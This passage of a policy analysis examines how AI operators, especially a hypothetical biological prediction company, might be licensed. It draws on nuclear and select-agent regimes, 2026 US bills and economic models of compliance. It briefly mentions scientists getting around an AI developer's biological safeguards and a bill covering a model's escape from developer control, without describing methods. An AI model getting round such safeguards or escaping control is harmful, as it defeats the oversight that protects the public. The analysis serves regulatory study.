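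Two large changes are still proposals. Part 57 would create a faster route for microreactors, with reviews of six months to a year. POWER's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that the rule would allow approval of fleets of identical reactors and could let one licensed operator oversee several. Public comments closed in June 2026, and in October the NRC still described the rule as proposed. The other proposal, issued on July 1, would revise much of Parts 50 and 52 and let companies make certain changes to approved designs without seeking an exemption. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final version before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

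Guerra and Khlaaf argue that demand for electricity to run AI is pushing regulators to abandon established safety practices without tested replacements. Longstreth and colleagues are more sympathetic to reform but warn that too much restructuring could slow the NRC down and damage public confidence. Nieh says the NRC will make its own decisions and will not "rubber stamp" another agency's work. It's too early to know who is right, since the final rules have barely had time to affect a license.

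The path for reactors already authorized by the Department of Energy or Defense raises a secrecy problem that an AI regulator would also face. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that some critics feared restrictions on those departments' classified data would weaken civilian oversight. Government tests of whether a model can help make a weapon may well be secret too, and a licensing agency that could not see the full results would have to trust whoever ran the tests.

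### Applying the rules to a model that changes

Section 50.59 works for a reactor because the company starts with a fixed design and well-understood physics. If it wants a different pump, engineers can calculate how the new one would affect the temperature of the fuel. When the prediction company retrains its model on new data, it cannot reliably tell from the training plan whether the new version will be better at predicting how a virus evades immunity. It has to train and test the model before it can judge whether the change makes a new kind of misuse possible.

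A license could avoid this problem by naming the tests for dangerous abilities and setting a limit for each. The company could then release a retrained model without approval if every result stayed within the limits. This resembles the combined license, which sets the tests before construction begins. The rule against changing the evaluation method would transfer especially well, because it would stop the company from switching to an easier test when a model failed. But a good result would show only that the test had not found a dangerous ability. Customers might find better ways to question the model, and anyone who obtained a copy could train it further, as researchers did with Evo 2.

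The nuclear timetable would also be too slow for AI. If the company retrained its model every three months and a license amendment took a year, the regulator would approve a version that the company had already replaced several times. Most updates would therefore have to go through without prior approval, and a summary every 24 months would cover about eight versions that the regulator had never examined. An AI version of the rule would need much faster reporting, probably before each release.

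Reactors are also less predictable than the comparison suggests. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the NRC's 1975 study of reactor accidents, the first major attempt to calculate their probabilities, overlooked several causes, including earthquakes and aging equipment. Still, unlike failing equipment, a person seeking a weapon would deliberately look for a way around the safety analysis. For deliberate attacks, the nuclear rules use a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defend against. An AI license could similarly describe a fraudulent customer with a given level of skill and money, and require the company to show that its checks would stop him.

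The proposed microreactor rule limits the possible harm. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation. The reactor could also contain no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material. No similar calculation exists for a scientific AI's prediction, because a customer can take it anywhere and the harm depends on what the customer does with it.

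The technical specifications don't require such a calculation. A license could require the prediction company to stop answering questions about dangerous pathogens whenever its identity checks or query logs failed, until it had fixed them. An inspector could check compliance without knowing everything the model could do, if someone outside the company could verify the logs.

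## Proposals to license AI operators

Much of the current debate about licensing AI companies dates to 2023, when researchers began citing the select agent program as a template. The debate has since moved to Congress, where most of the bills would let the government stop a dangerous AI model, but few would require a company to get permission before running one.

### The first proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by 24 authors, described two kinds of license. A deployment license would let a developer offer a model widely as long as it met a set of safety standards. A development license would come earlier, and might require the developer to protect the model from theft and assess its risks before training it. The earlier license seemed necessary because a thief could take a model before its release, and because a company could use a model internally without releasing it, as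 a drug maker with its own scientific predictor might.

The paper reserved licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that lighter rules could not control. It also covered only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. It left narrow models, such as one that optimizes the virulence of pathogens, to "more targeted regulation". The prediction company would therefore fall within the proposal only if its model started as a foundation model.

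In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) considered licensing a third stage, the hardware. The owner of a large data center could need a license to host the training of powerful models. The developer would need one license to train a model there and another to release it. Smith suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency as the regulator, and thought speed might be the regulator's most important quality.

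*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes the fullest case for copying the select agent program. It concludes that the program is a good precedent because the program requires a license for research as well as for later use, but only when the work is high-risk. From 2003 through 2016, the program suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 institutions, and about 300 were registered in 2016. From 2014 to 2021, it refused 8 of the 20 proposals that met its definition of a restricted experiment. Three former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that registration worked.

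This is fair evidence that the program stops some risky work, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. The 10 cases accumulated over 14 years, so comparing them with a single year's registrations makes enforcement look more frequent than it was. All three officials had also worked as inspectors for the program they were judging.

*Catching bugs* also found a serious weakness in the program, which regulates pathogens already known to be dangerous but misses engineered ones that do not exist yet. Canada requires a license for research on new pathogens too. Applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them, while the government still uses a list to regulate known threats. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommended a similar mixture for AI. They admitted that experts may disagree too much about an unprecedented danger for a risk assessment to help the regulator much, and that the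 regulator might then have to slow or pause development until better methods exist.

*Certified Safe*, which would approve models much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, set out a detailed procedure in 2024. It would apply to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation:

1. Before training, the company would describe the model, predict its abilities and show that its security was adequate. The regulator would then authorize the training.
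2. During training, the regulator would specify what the company had to demonstrate, and the company would plan experiments to demonstrate it.
3. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.
4. If the model passed, the regulator would issue conditions for its use and duties that continued after release.

The proposal acknowledged that nobody yet had a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for testing them. A company could also evade the process by using a model internally without telling anyone.

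### Objections

Guha and colleagues object that licensing would be slow and difficult to set up, and its supporters concede much of this. Smith says the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that early rules could become fixed before anyone understands the risks, and that a regulator with too little expertise may come to serve the companies it oversees. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that select agent inspectors mostly have the knowledge they need, but expected the government to have more trouble hiring AI experts.

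The feasibility objection is strongest against a license that depends on proving a model safe. A regulator can check whether a company verifies its customers, or who can copy its model, without a mature science of evaluation. It would still need that science to decide which models justify such checks.

Another worry is that licensing would protect the largest companies, because they can most easily afford to comply. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests subsidies for smaller ones. With scientific predictors, having few licensed companies would also weaken enforcement. If the rules left only one licensed company selling predictions to vaccine makers, the regulator could hardly suspend it without cutting off their supply.

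Licensing could also slow useful science. One of the officials in *Catching bugs* described a researcher who expected to wait a year to register for work with select agents. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on required security. A later literature review found contradictory evidence on innovation. A year's wait would still be a serious problem for a company whose customers were trying to control an outbreak before it spread.

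Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Smith, who is much more open to licensing, also fears that overbroad restrictions could halt progress and damage the country's technological position.

Some politicians object that licensing would permit too much. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This argument applies less to a scientific predictor, because its danger comes mainly from the people who use it.

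### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump can still veto bills they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

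Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, disclaims mandatory licensing, and Tam's *United States* describes a federal approach that relies largely on voluntary safeguards led by industry. Federal practice may be stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. States have passed binding laws with duties such as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and undergoing audits, but Tam describes none that requires a license.

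Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that the chance of a law before the elections was essentially gone. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3 will have to be reintroduced.

Two of the proposals would clearly require permission in advance. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the closest to an operator's license. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every 10 years, high-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release, and safety inspectors could order an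 emergency shutdown. The prediction company would probably need a charter whatever its size, though the framework doesn't define "AI company". The framework would also bar chartered companies from owning pharmaceutical businesses, which could make it hard for a drug maker to run its own predictor. Jayapal has published the framework but has not introduced it as a bill.

The other proposal is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime for advanced models, because a company would need approval before releasing one. That makes it closer to product approval than to a license for the company that runs the model. The Act relies on independent organizations to verify models. Schiff had argued in September that the law should require independent monitors at all AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

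The remaining proposals mainly give the government power to intervene:

- The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it, would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, assess safety and undergo independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
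- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Department block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out.
- A Senate draft from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block certain unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, reported that companies could challenge a decision in federal court. It would cover only the most advanced models. The senators had published no text when Stan wrote in September.
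- Anthropic's draft bill would have registered outside evaluators review large developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that, in the foreseeable near future, it could cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
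- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for defying an emergency order as $20 million a day.

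A license differs from all five because the company must satisfy the regulator before it can operate. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until the government has satisfied a judge. That delay could matter a great deal for biological predictions, because shutting down the model doesn't take back the answers customers already have.

Anthropic's position has since moved toward earlier checks. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments before training, independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. He still opposed a general pause in development.

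Several of these proposals would probably not cover the prediction company. The Kill Switch Act applies only if a system took more than $100 million of computing to train and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A specialized biological model could fall far below these thresholds and still give dangerous answers. Even a Scientist AI that cost billions to train would fall outside the Kill Switch Act until its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in a year.

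The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. That could recreate the conflict of interest that Congress removed from nuclear regulation in 1974. The department's existing AI testing center has changed its name twice, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask how recent changes in staff and leadership have affected the center's capacity and independence.

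### What biosecurity policy leaves out

Existing biosecurity rules don't fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that, apart from the select agent program, the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties. The White House issued two policies in 2026, and both focus on physical work.

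The first policy, from July, restricts research that would make pathogens more dangerous. It applies when a laboratory plans to create or modify such a pathogen from a computer-generated design. Unless a country or organization of concern is involved, it does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models that could design new pathogens. The prediction company could therefore build its model and sell its answers without breaching the policy, as long as it did not work with such a country or organization.

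The second policy, from November 5, requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from certified suppliers, which must verify both the customer and the sequence. These duties apply to suppliers and buyers, but not necessarily to the developers of AI models used for an order.

Screening at the point of manufacture seems worth having, but it has too many gaps to make checks on the model unnecessary. A predicted pathogen is harmless until someone makes it, and many designs will not work, so society would have less need to license the model if suppliers caught every dangerous order. But the rule about where to buy applies only to recipients of federal money, and the Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that current screening tools could miss new AI-designed sequences.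 A prediction might also help someone alter a pathogen they already have.

### Legal limits

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new statute before an agency could create an AI license, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The select agent statute does not authorize AI licensing because it covers only biological agents and toxins. A new statute would also have to let the regulator move quickly, because ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

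Free speech is a harder limit. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people write to train and run a model, but probably not the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because weights instruct a machine and do not convey ideas between people. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about whether a researcher needed a government license to share encryption software. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

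A condition on who can copy the prediction company's weights should therefore be fairly safe from challenge, but a condition on the answers it gives is riskier. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with language models as an amplified form of the user's own speech. That reasoning fits a predictor less well, because its user is asking for information rather than conveying a message. But the Constitution also protects listeners, and a vaccine researcher could argue that the government was keeping scientific knowledge from her.

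Requiring permission before speech is a prior restraint, which courts usually presume unconstitutional. To justify an outright ban on publishing research, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing scheme for models if it has proper procedural safeguards. A license could probably control access to the prediction service, but it would be much less effective at stopping a legitimate customer from publishing what they learned.

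Due process is a smaller obstacle. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Once licensed, the prediction company would have a strong claim to notice and a hearing before permanently losing its license. A regulator could still lawfully suspend the license immediately if a hearing followed soon afterward, as the nuclear regime allows.

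### A draft license for the prediction company

The draft below assumes that Congress has passed the necessary statute and that the company's model has met whatever test triggers the license requirement. The conditions are in italics.

1. *The license covers the named models, every copy of them and every data center that holds one. It lasts three years, and the company may not transfer it without the regulator's consent.* The select agent rules supply the list of items and places and the three-year limit. The nuclear rules supply the need for consent to transfer the license. The regulator would have to invent an inventory of digital copies that included backups. If the company rented its computers, their owner could need a separate license, as Smith suggested for training.

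2. *A named executive is responsible for compliance and has authority to stop sales.* This is the select agent program's responsible official in a commercial setting. Jayapal's charter framework offers a useful addition, which is to make executives certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

3. *Nobody may have the ability to copy a model, change a safeguard or approve a customer without a federal background check and continuing review.* Both regimes supply most of this, and the nuclear rules also offer the idea of licensing the most important employees individually. Congress would have to extend the FBI's select agent checks to AI staff. It would also have to decide when an employee's misconduct was a crime. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who disable technical safeguards.

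4. *Foreign nationals who are not permanent residents need separate approval before they can reach the weights, wherever they work.* The select agent law's ban on nationals of designated terrorism-supporting countries would not be enough, because the list of countries is short and has never included China, whose intelligence services might want the model. American databases may also contain little about someone who has lived abroad. The regulator would need help from allied governments, or could require the company to let such employees work on a model without being able to download it. A ban by nationality would be simpler, but it would exclude people the company needs and would not stop a citizen from taking a bribe.

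5. *The company must verify every customer's identity. Before answering questions about dangerous pathogens, it must also confirm the customer's institution, purpose and authority to do the work.* The select agent rules supply a small precedent in the recipient checks attached to their toxin exemption. The nuclear design basis threat, rewritten to describe a fraudulent customer, could set the standard for the checks. The rest is new. The company would have to detect people who share accounts, resell answers or divide a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. It would also need a way to verify foreign institutions that American inspectors can't visit. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, including regional restrictions, though it did not claim that they meant harm. Even a real scientist at a real laboratory may therefore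 be someone the company should have refused.

6. *The company may not answer certain questions unless the regulator has approved the project.* The model for this is the select agent program's list of restricted experiments. The regulator would have to define the questions narrowly, for example as requests for changes that would help a listed virus escape an existing vaccine. It would also have to answer quickly and allow an appeal, because this is the condition most likely to provoke a free speech challenge.

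7. *The company may release a retrained model without approval if it passes the tests named in the license. It must send the results to the regulator before release and may not change the tests.* The nuclear rules supply the division between changes a company can make itself and changes that need an amendment. The tests themselves would have to be invented, and someone would have to keep improving them as researchers found new ways to draw dangerous answers from a model.

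8. *The company must keep a record of every query and every use of the weights in a form it cannot alter. Inspectors may arrive unannounced and must visit at least once a year.* Both regimes allow inspections, but the select agent regulations set no minimum number. Neither has had to rely so heavily on digital records that the inspected company produces. An outside organization could hold a copy, which would create another target for thieves, since the queries would reveal both trade secrets and dangerous ideas. Evaluators working inside the company could test whether the records were complete.

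9. *If identity checks or query records fail, the company must stop answering questions about dangerous pathogens until they work again. It must report a suspected theft of a model immediately.* The first part copies the technical specifications of a nuclear plant, and the second copies the select agent rule on lost or stolen material. The AI bills are slower. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days to report an incident, and Anthropic's draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A thief could copy a model again and again in either period.

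10. *The company must hold insurance or other funds for harm to others.* The nuclear regime supplies this duty, while the select agent regulations have no equivalent. The amount is difficult to set because a single answer could contribute to an outbreak of almost any size, and a court might be unable to trace the outbreak to that answer.

11. *The regulator may suspend the license immediately if public safety requires it, with a prompt hearing afterward. Penalties accumulate for each day of a violation.* Both regimes can act before an appeal is over, and the nuclear rules supply the daily penalty. To make suspension believable during an outbreak, the license could also borrow the government's power to keep a nuclear plant running after revocation. A national laboratory would hold a secure copy of the model and answer urgent questions from vaccine makers. The laboratory would need people who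 already knew how to run the model, so it would have to train them and pay them for years in which they might never be needed.

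## Economic theory of compliance by a profit-seeking licensee

Most conditions in the draft license would cost the prediction company money. A company that cared only about profit would comply with them if breaking them cost more on average than it brought in.

### When compliance pays

Suppose the company is deciding whether to skip identity checks on customers who ask about dangerous pathogens. Skipping them would bring in extra profit, G. The regulator has a probability p of detecting the violation. If it does, the company pays a fine, F, and has a probability r of losing its license. The license's present value, V, is what the future profits it makes possible are worth today.

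Getting caught therefore costs the company F + r × V on average. Since the regulator catches it only with probability p, the company does at least as well by complying when

G ≤ p × (F + r × V).

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) applied this approach to offenders in general, who weigh their gain against the punishment multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a company would gain $200 million by breaking the rules, the chance of detection is 10%, the fine (F) is $20 million and the license is worth $10 billion (V). The company complies only if F + r × V is at least $2 billion, where r is the chance of revocation after detection. This means r × V must be at least $1.98 billion, so r must be at least about 20%.

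The fine hardly matters here because it costs the company $2 million on average, or 1% of what it gains. Raising the fine to $100 million, roughly what a year of daily nuclear penalties could reach in theory, would only reduce the required chance of revocation to 19%. Detection matters much more because its probability multiplies both the fine and the loss from revocation. The table keeps the same invented gain and fine and shows how likely revocation must be for the company to comply.

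| License value | If the chance of detection is 10% | If the chance of detection is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 20% | 6% |
| $5 billion | 40% | 13% |
| $2 billion | 99% | 32% |
| $1 billion | Even certain revocation is not enough | 65% |

The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *law, public enforcement of* (2008) explains that a regulator can save money and maintain deterrence by inspecting less and punishing more, but that this puts more risk on people who dislike risk, and the harm can exceed the savings. A rare, enormous penalty would also be hard on a company that broke a rule by mistake.

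The formula treats the company as one person who knows the odds. In practice, a sales manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may share in the gain and leave before the company loses its license.

### Why a company might not believe in revocation

The company acts on its own estimate of r, which it may have good reason to think is close to zero. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, discuss agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a license. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that an agency can do it only for the most extraordinary offenses. The book compares this with mandatory prison terms for drunk driving, which lead many police officers not to make an arrest.

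Their argument is about severity, but a regulator may also hesitate to revoke the license because vaccine makers depend on the company. The regulator wants the company to believe that a violation will lead to revocation, but once the violation has happened, revocation can no longer prevent it. If the company in the example expects the regulator to hesitate and puts r at 2%, the violation costs it $22 million on average and brings in $200 million. The company could also lower r on purpose by making health agencies rely on it. The draft license includes a spare copy of the model at a national laboratory, which would help counter this.

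Ayres and Braithwaite's own solution is an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts with persuasion and, if the company resists, moves up through a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution and license suspension to license revocation. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Each step is only a little harsher than the one before, so the regulator can usually find a penalty it is willing to use.

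A moderate penalty can deter as much as revocation if the regulator is more likely to impose it. Suppose the regulator could bar the prediction company from answering questions about dangerous pathogens for six months, which would cost the company $1 billion. A 50% chance of this would cost the company $500 million on average, the same as a 5% chance of losing a $10 billion license. With both threats and the $20 million fine, being caught would cost $1.02 billion on average. That is still too little to deter a violation if the chance of detection is 10%, but enough if it is 20%. Graduated penalties therefore make the threat more believable, but the regulator still needs inspectors to catch violations.

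The pyramid also makes delay less attractive. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a company puts off complying, even when compliance is cheap, because it expects to negotiate a better deal later. Waiting is no longer profitable if penalties and inspections increase while the company holds out.

Lawmakers could go further and make some penalties automatic, for example by requiring a suspension whenever a company has switched off its query records. This would take the decision away from a regulator who might be afraid to impose the penalty. But as the drunk driving example suggests, an inspector who thought the automatic penalty was too harsh might not record the violation, so r would rise and p would fall.

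Friendly inspections may raise p. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, coal mine safety directors quietly told inspectors about hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix, and inspectors nearly always left a nursing home with a useful tip from the staff. Inspectors who behaved like tough law enforcers learned little. Ayres and Braithwaite add that staff would have less reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone.

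The evidence for the pyramid as a whole is weaker. Research on 96 Australian regulatory agencies found that one group had enormous powers, such as closing a business or stopping production on an oil rig, but never or hardly ever used them. This could be because the threat worked so well that these agencies had no need to act, or because they were too timid to act.

### A license worth keeping

The table shows that a valuable license makes a company easier to deter. Banking economists have studied this idea for decades, because a bank also needs government permission to operate and can make money by exposing others to risk. With deposit insurance, a bank that makes risky loans keeps the profits if they succeed, while the insurer covers much of the loss if the bank fails. But a failed bank also loses its charter and all its future profits, so a bank with a more valuable charter should be more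 careful.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for decades, then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. He hypothesized that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, and that banks responded by making riskier investments and holding less capital. An earlier working paper with the same title tested this on 85 large banking firms from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that risk rose as charter values fell, but later studies of the link have had mixed results.

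Li and Song (2023), in *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that banks with more market power over deposits had much safer loans. Differences in size, funding or location did not explain the pattern. This fits the theory, but market power was not assigned at random, so something else might explain both the market power and the safer loans.

Competition could also make banks more cautious. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* models a bank that may choose safer loans when its margins are thinner, because it is closer to failure. But in the model, the thinner margins reduce stability more than the added caution increases it, so competition still makes banks less stable overall.

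The comparison with AI has a serious weakness. A bank that makes enough bad loans will eventually run out of money, and everyone will notice, but the prediction company could sell answers to a dangerous customer for years without any sign of trouble in its accounts. Even the threat of losing a license worth $100 billion could fail to deter it if the chance of detection were close to zero.

A regulator could raise the value of each license by granting only a few, but this would also make each company harder to replace. Suppose a single licensee has a license worth $10 billion and a 2% chance of losing it if caught breaking the rules. Its expected loss when caught is $200 million. If three companies each have a license worth $3 billion and a 30% chance of losing it, each has an expected loss of $900 million. These invented figures illustrate why a few competing licensees may be easier to control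 than one very profitable one.

### What protected profits can buy

A company with a valuable license also has more to spend on politics. In the first example, a 20% chance of revocation makes the violation slightly unprofitable. If lobbying reduced that chance to 10%, the violation would bring in $98 million more than it cost, so the company could spend nearly that much on lobbying and still profit. Companies can also lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

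In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Every industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it. An industry often prefers this to a cash subsidy, because new companies would arrive to share the cash. Politicians supply the rules in return for votes and money. The public pays through higher prices, but each person loses too little to make it worth learning about the issue and fighting it. Stigler also conjectured that industries with fewer, larger companies can put more into a political campaign. This is a worry if only a handful of companies can afford an AI license.

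Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, states tended to set stricter truck weight limits where railroads made shorter hauls and so had more to fear from trucks. The length of rail hauls, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. His statistics on licensed occupations were much weaker. The size of an occupation and its concentration in cities explained at most a third of the variation in when states began to license it, and usually far less. He conceded that these results were not robust.

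Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, but it became the usual name for his idea. Later scholars have asked for better proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring capture from the fact that an industry benefits, since almost any rule benefits somebody. They would require a researcher to:

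- state what the public interest is, in a way that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to explain a good part of the change.

One chapter of their book reexamines the Federal Radio Commission's famous refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Historians had often blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out rivals, but the chapter found essentially no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision.

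Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation or starting again, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. In the book's *Conclusion*, they report that credible evidence of strong capture is hard to find. This is partly because they set a standard that New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls "exceptionally demanding". Industry influence may be common even if it can rarely be proved.

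Moss and Carpenter think that companies now try to weaken rules more often than they try to keep out competitors. An AI company might do both, by supporting expensive tests for new applicants and fewer inspections for existing licensees. It would not need to bribe anyone. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains how the prospect of a later job in the industry can influence a regulator without any explicit agreement. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, describes how social ties and shared identities can bias what regulators believe. An AI agency would be exposed to both influences, because many of the people who understand the models work for the companies that make them. But relying on these people for information would not by itself prove capture, since a regulator acting in the public interest would need the same information.

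### Why not simply let victims sue?

If the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a reason to be careful without a license. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches by asking:

1. whether the company or the government knows more about the risk
2. whether the company could pay for all the harm
3. whether victims might fail to sue
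4. which approach costs less to administer.

On the first question, the prediction company knows its model and customers better than any regulator, which favors liability, but the government may have secret intelligence about who wants a weapon, which favors regulation. The second and third questions strongly favor regulation, because an outbreak could cost more than the company owns and be hard to trace to it. Administrative costs favor liability, because a court acts only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to inspect every year.

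Suppose a violation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the company can pay at most $15 billion and a court has a 50% chance of tracing the outbreak to it, the violation adds only $750,000 to its expected legal costs. The threat of a lawsuit would barely affect its decision whether to comply, though it could matter much more for smaller accidents with an obvious cause.

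In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because the regulator lacks perfect information and the company may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Shavell concludes that using both is generally better. A license could require the prediction company to take precautions that an inspector can check, while liability would give the company some reason to take others that the regulator hadn't thought of.

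### Races and unlicensed rivals

In a fast-moving industry, a license could quickly lose its value, which the examples so far have treated as fixed. Suppose the license brings in $1 billion at the end of every year, and the company discounts future income at 10% a year. The license is worth $10 billion. If there is also a 20% chance each year that a rival's better model makes the company's own model worthless, the license is worth about $3.3 billion, and the chance of revocation needed to deter the original violation rises from 20% to about 60%.

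A race could also increase the gain from cheating. If the first company to offer a new kind of prediction will win most of the customers, a company may gain far more by skipping a month of safety tests than the tests would have cost. And a company that expects to lose the race has little reason to protect its license. Keeley proposed the same mechanism for banks, although the value of an AI company's license may change much faster.

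Unlicensed competitors are a harder problem, because the regulator can't make them slow down. Stigler thought it impossible to regulate only part of a market, since customers and suppliers would go around the rules. A vaccine maker that could download a good enough model, or buy predictions from a foreign company with no identity checks, would pay less for the licensed service. That would reduce the value of the license, but it might also reduce the gain from cheating, because the licensed company would have fewer customers to win. The overall effect on compliance depends on which falls faster.

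The government could help keep a license valuable by buying predictions only from licensed companies, or by requiring drug makers that submit predictions to regulators to do the same. It could also prosecute domestic companies that sell predictions without a license. This would protect companies that follow the rules from being undercut, but it would do little about a model people can run on their own computers. The better such models became, the less a licensee would lose by giving up its license.

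## Price-Anderson and financial responsibility for AI operators

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell gives this inability to pay as one reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

Suppose the prediction company is worth $2 billion, and a better system for checking customers would cut the chance of a $100 billion outbreak by 1 in 1,000. The system is worth $100 million to the public, but it saves the company only $2 million on average, because the company can lose at most $2 billion. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that point.

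Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. If the company had to carry $20 billion of coverage, the better system would save its insurer $20 million on average, and the insurer could demand the system or charge more without it. But insurance creates moral hazard, because a company takes less care when somebody else will pay. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer. His argument can be checked against the record of the American nuclear industry, which has had compulsory insurance since 1957.

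### How the Price-Anderson Act works

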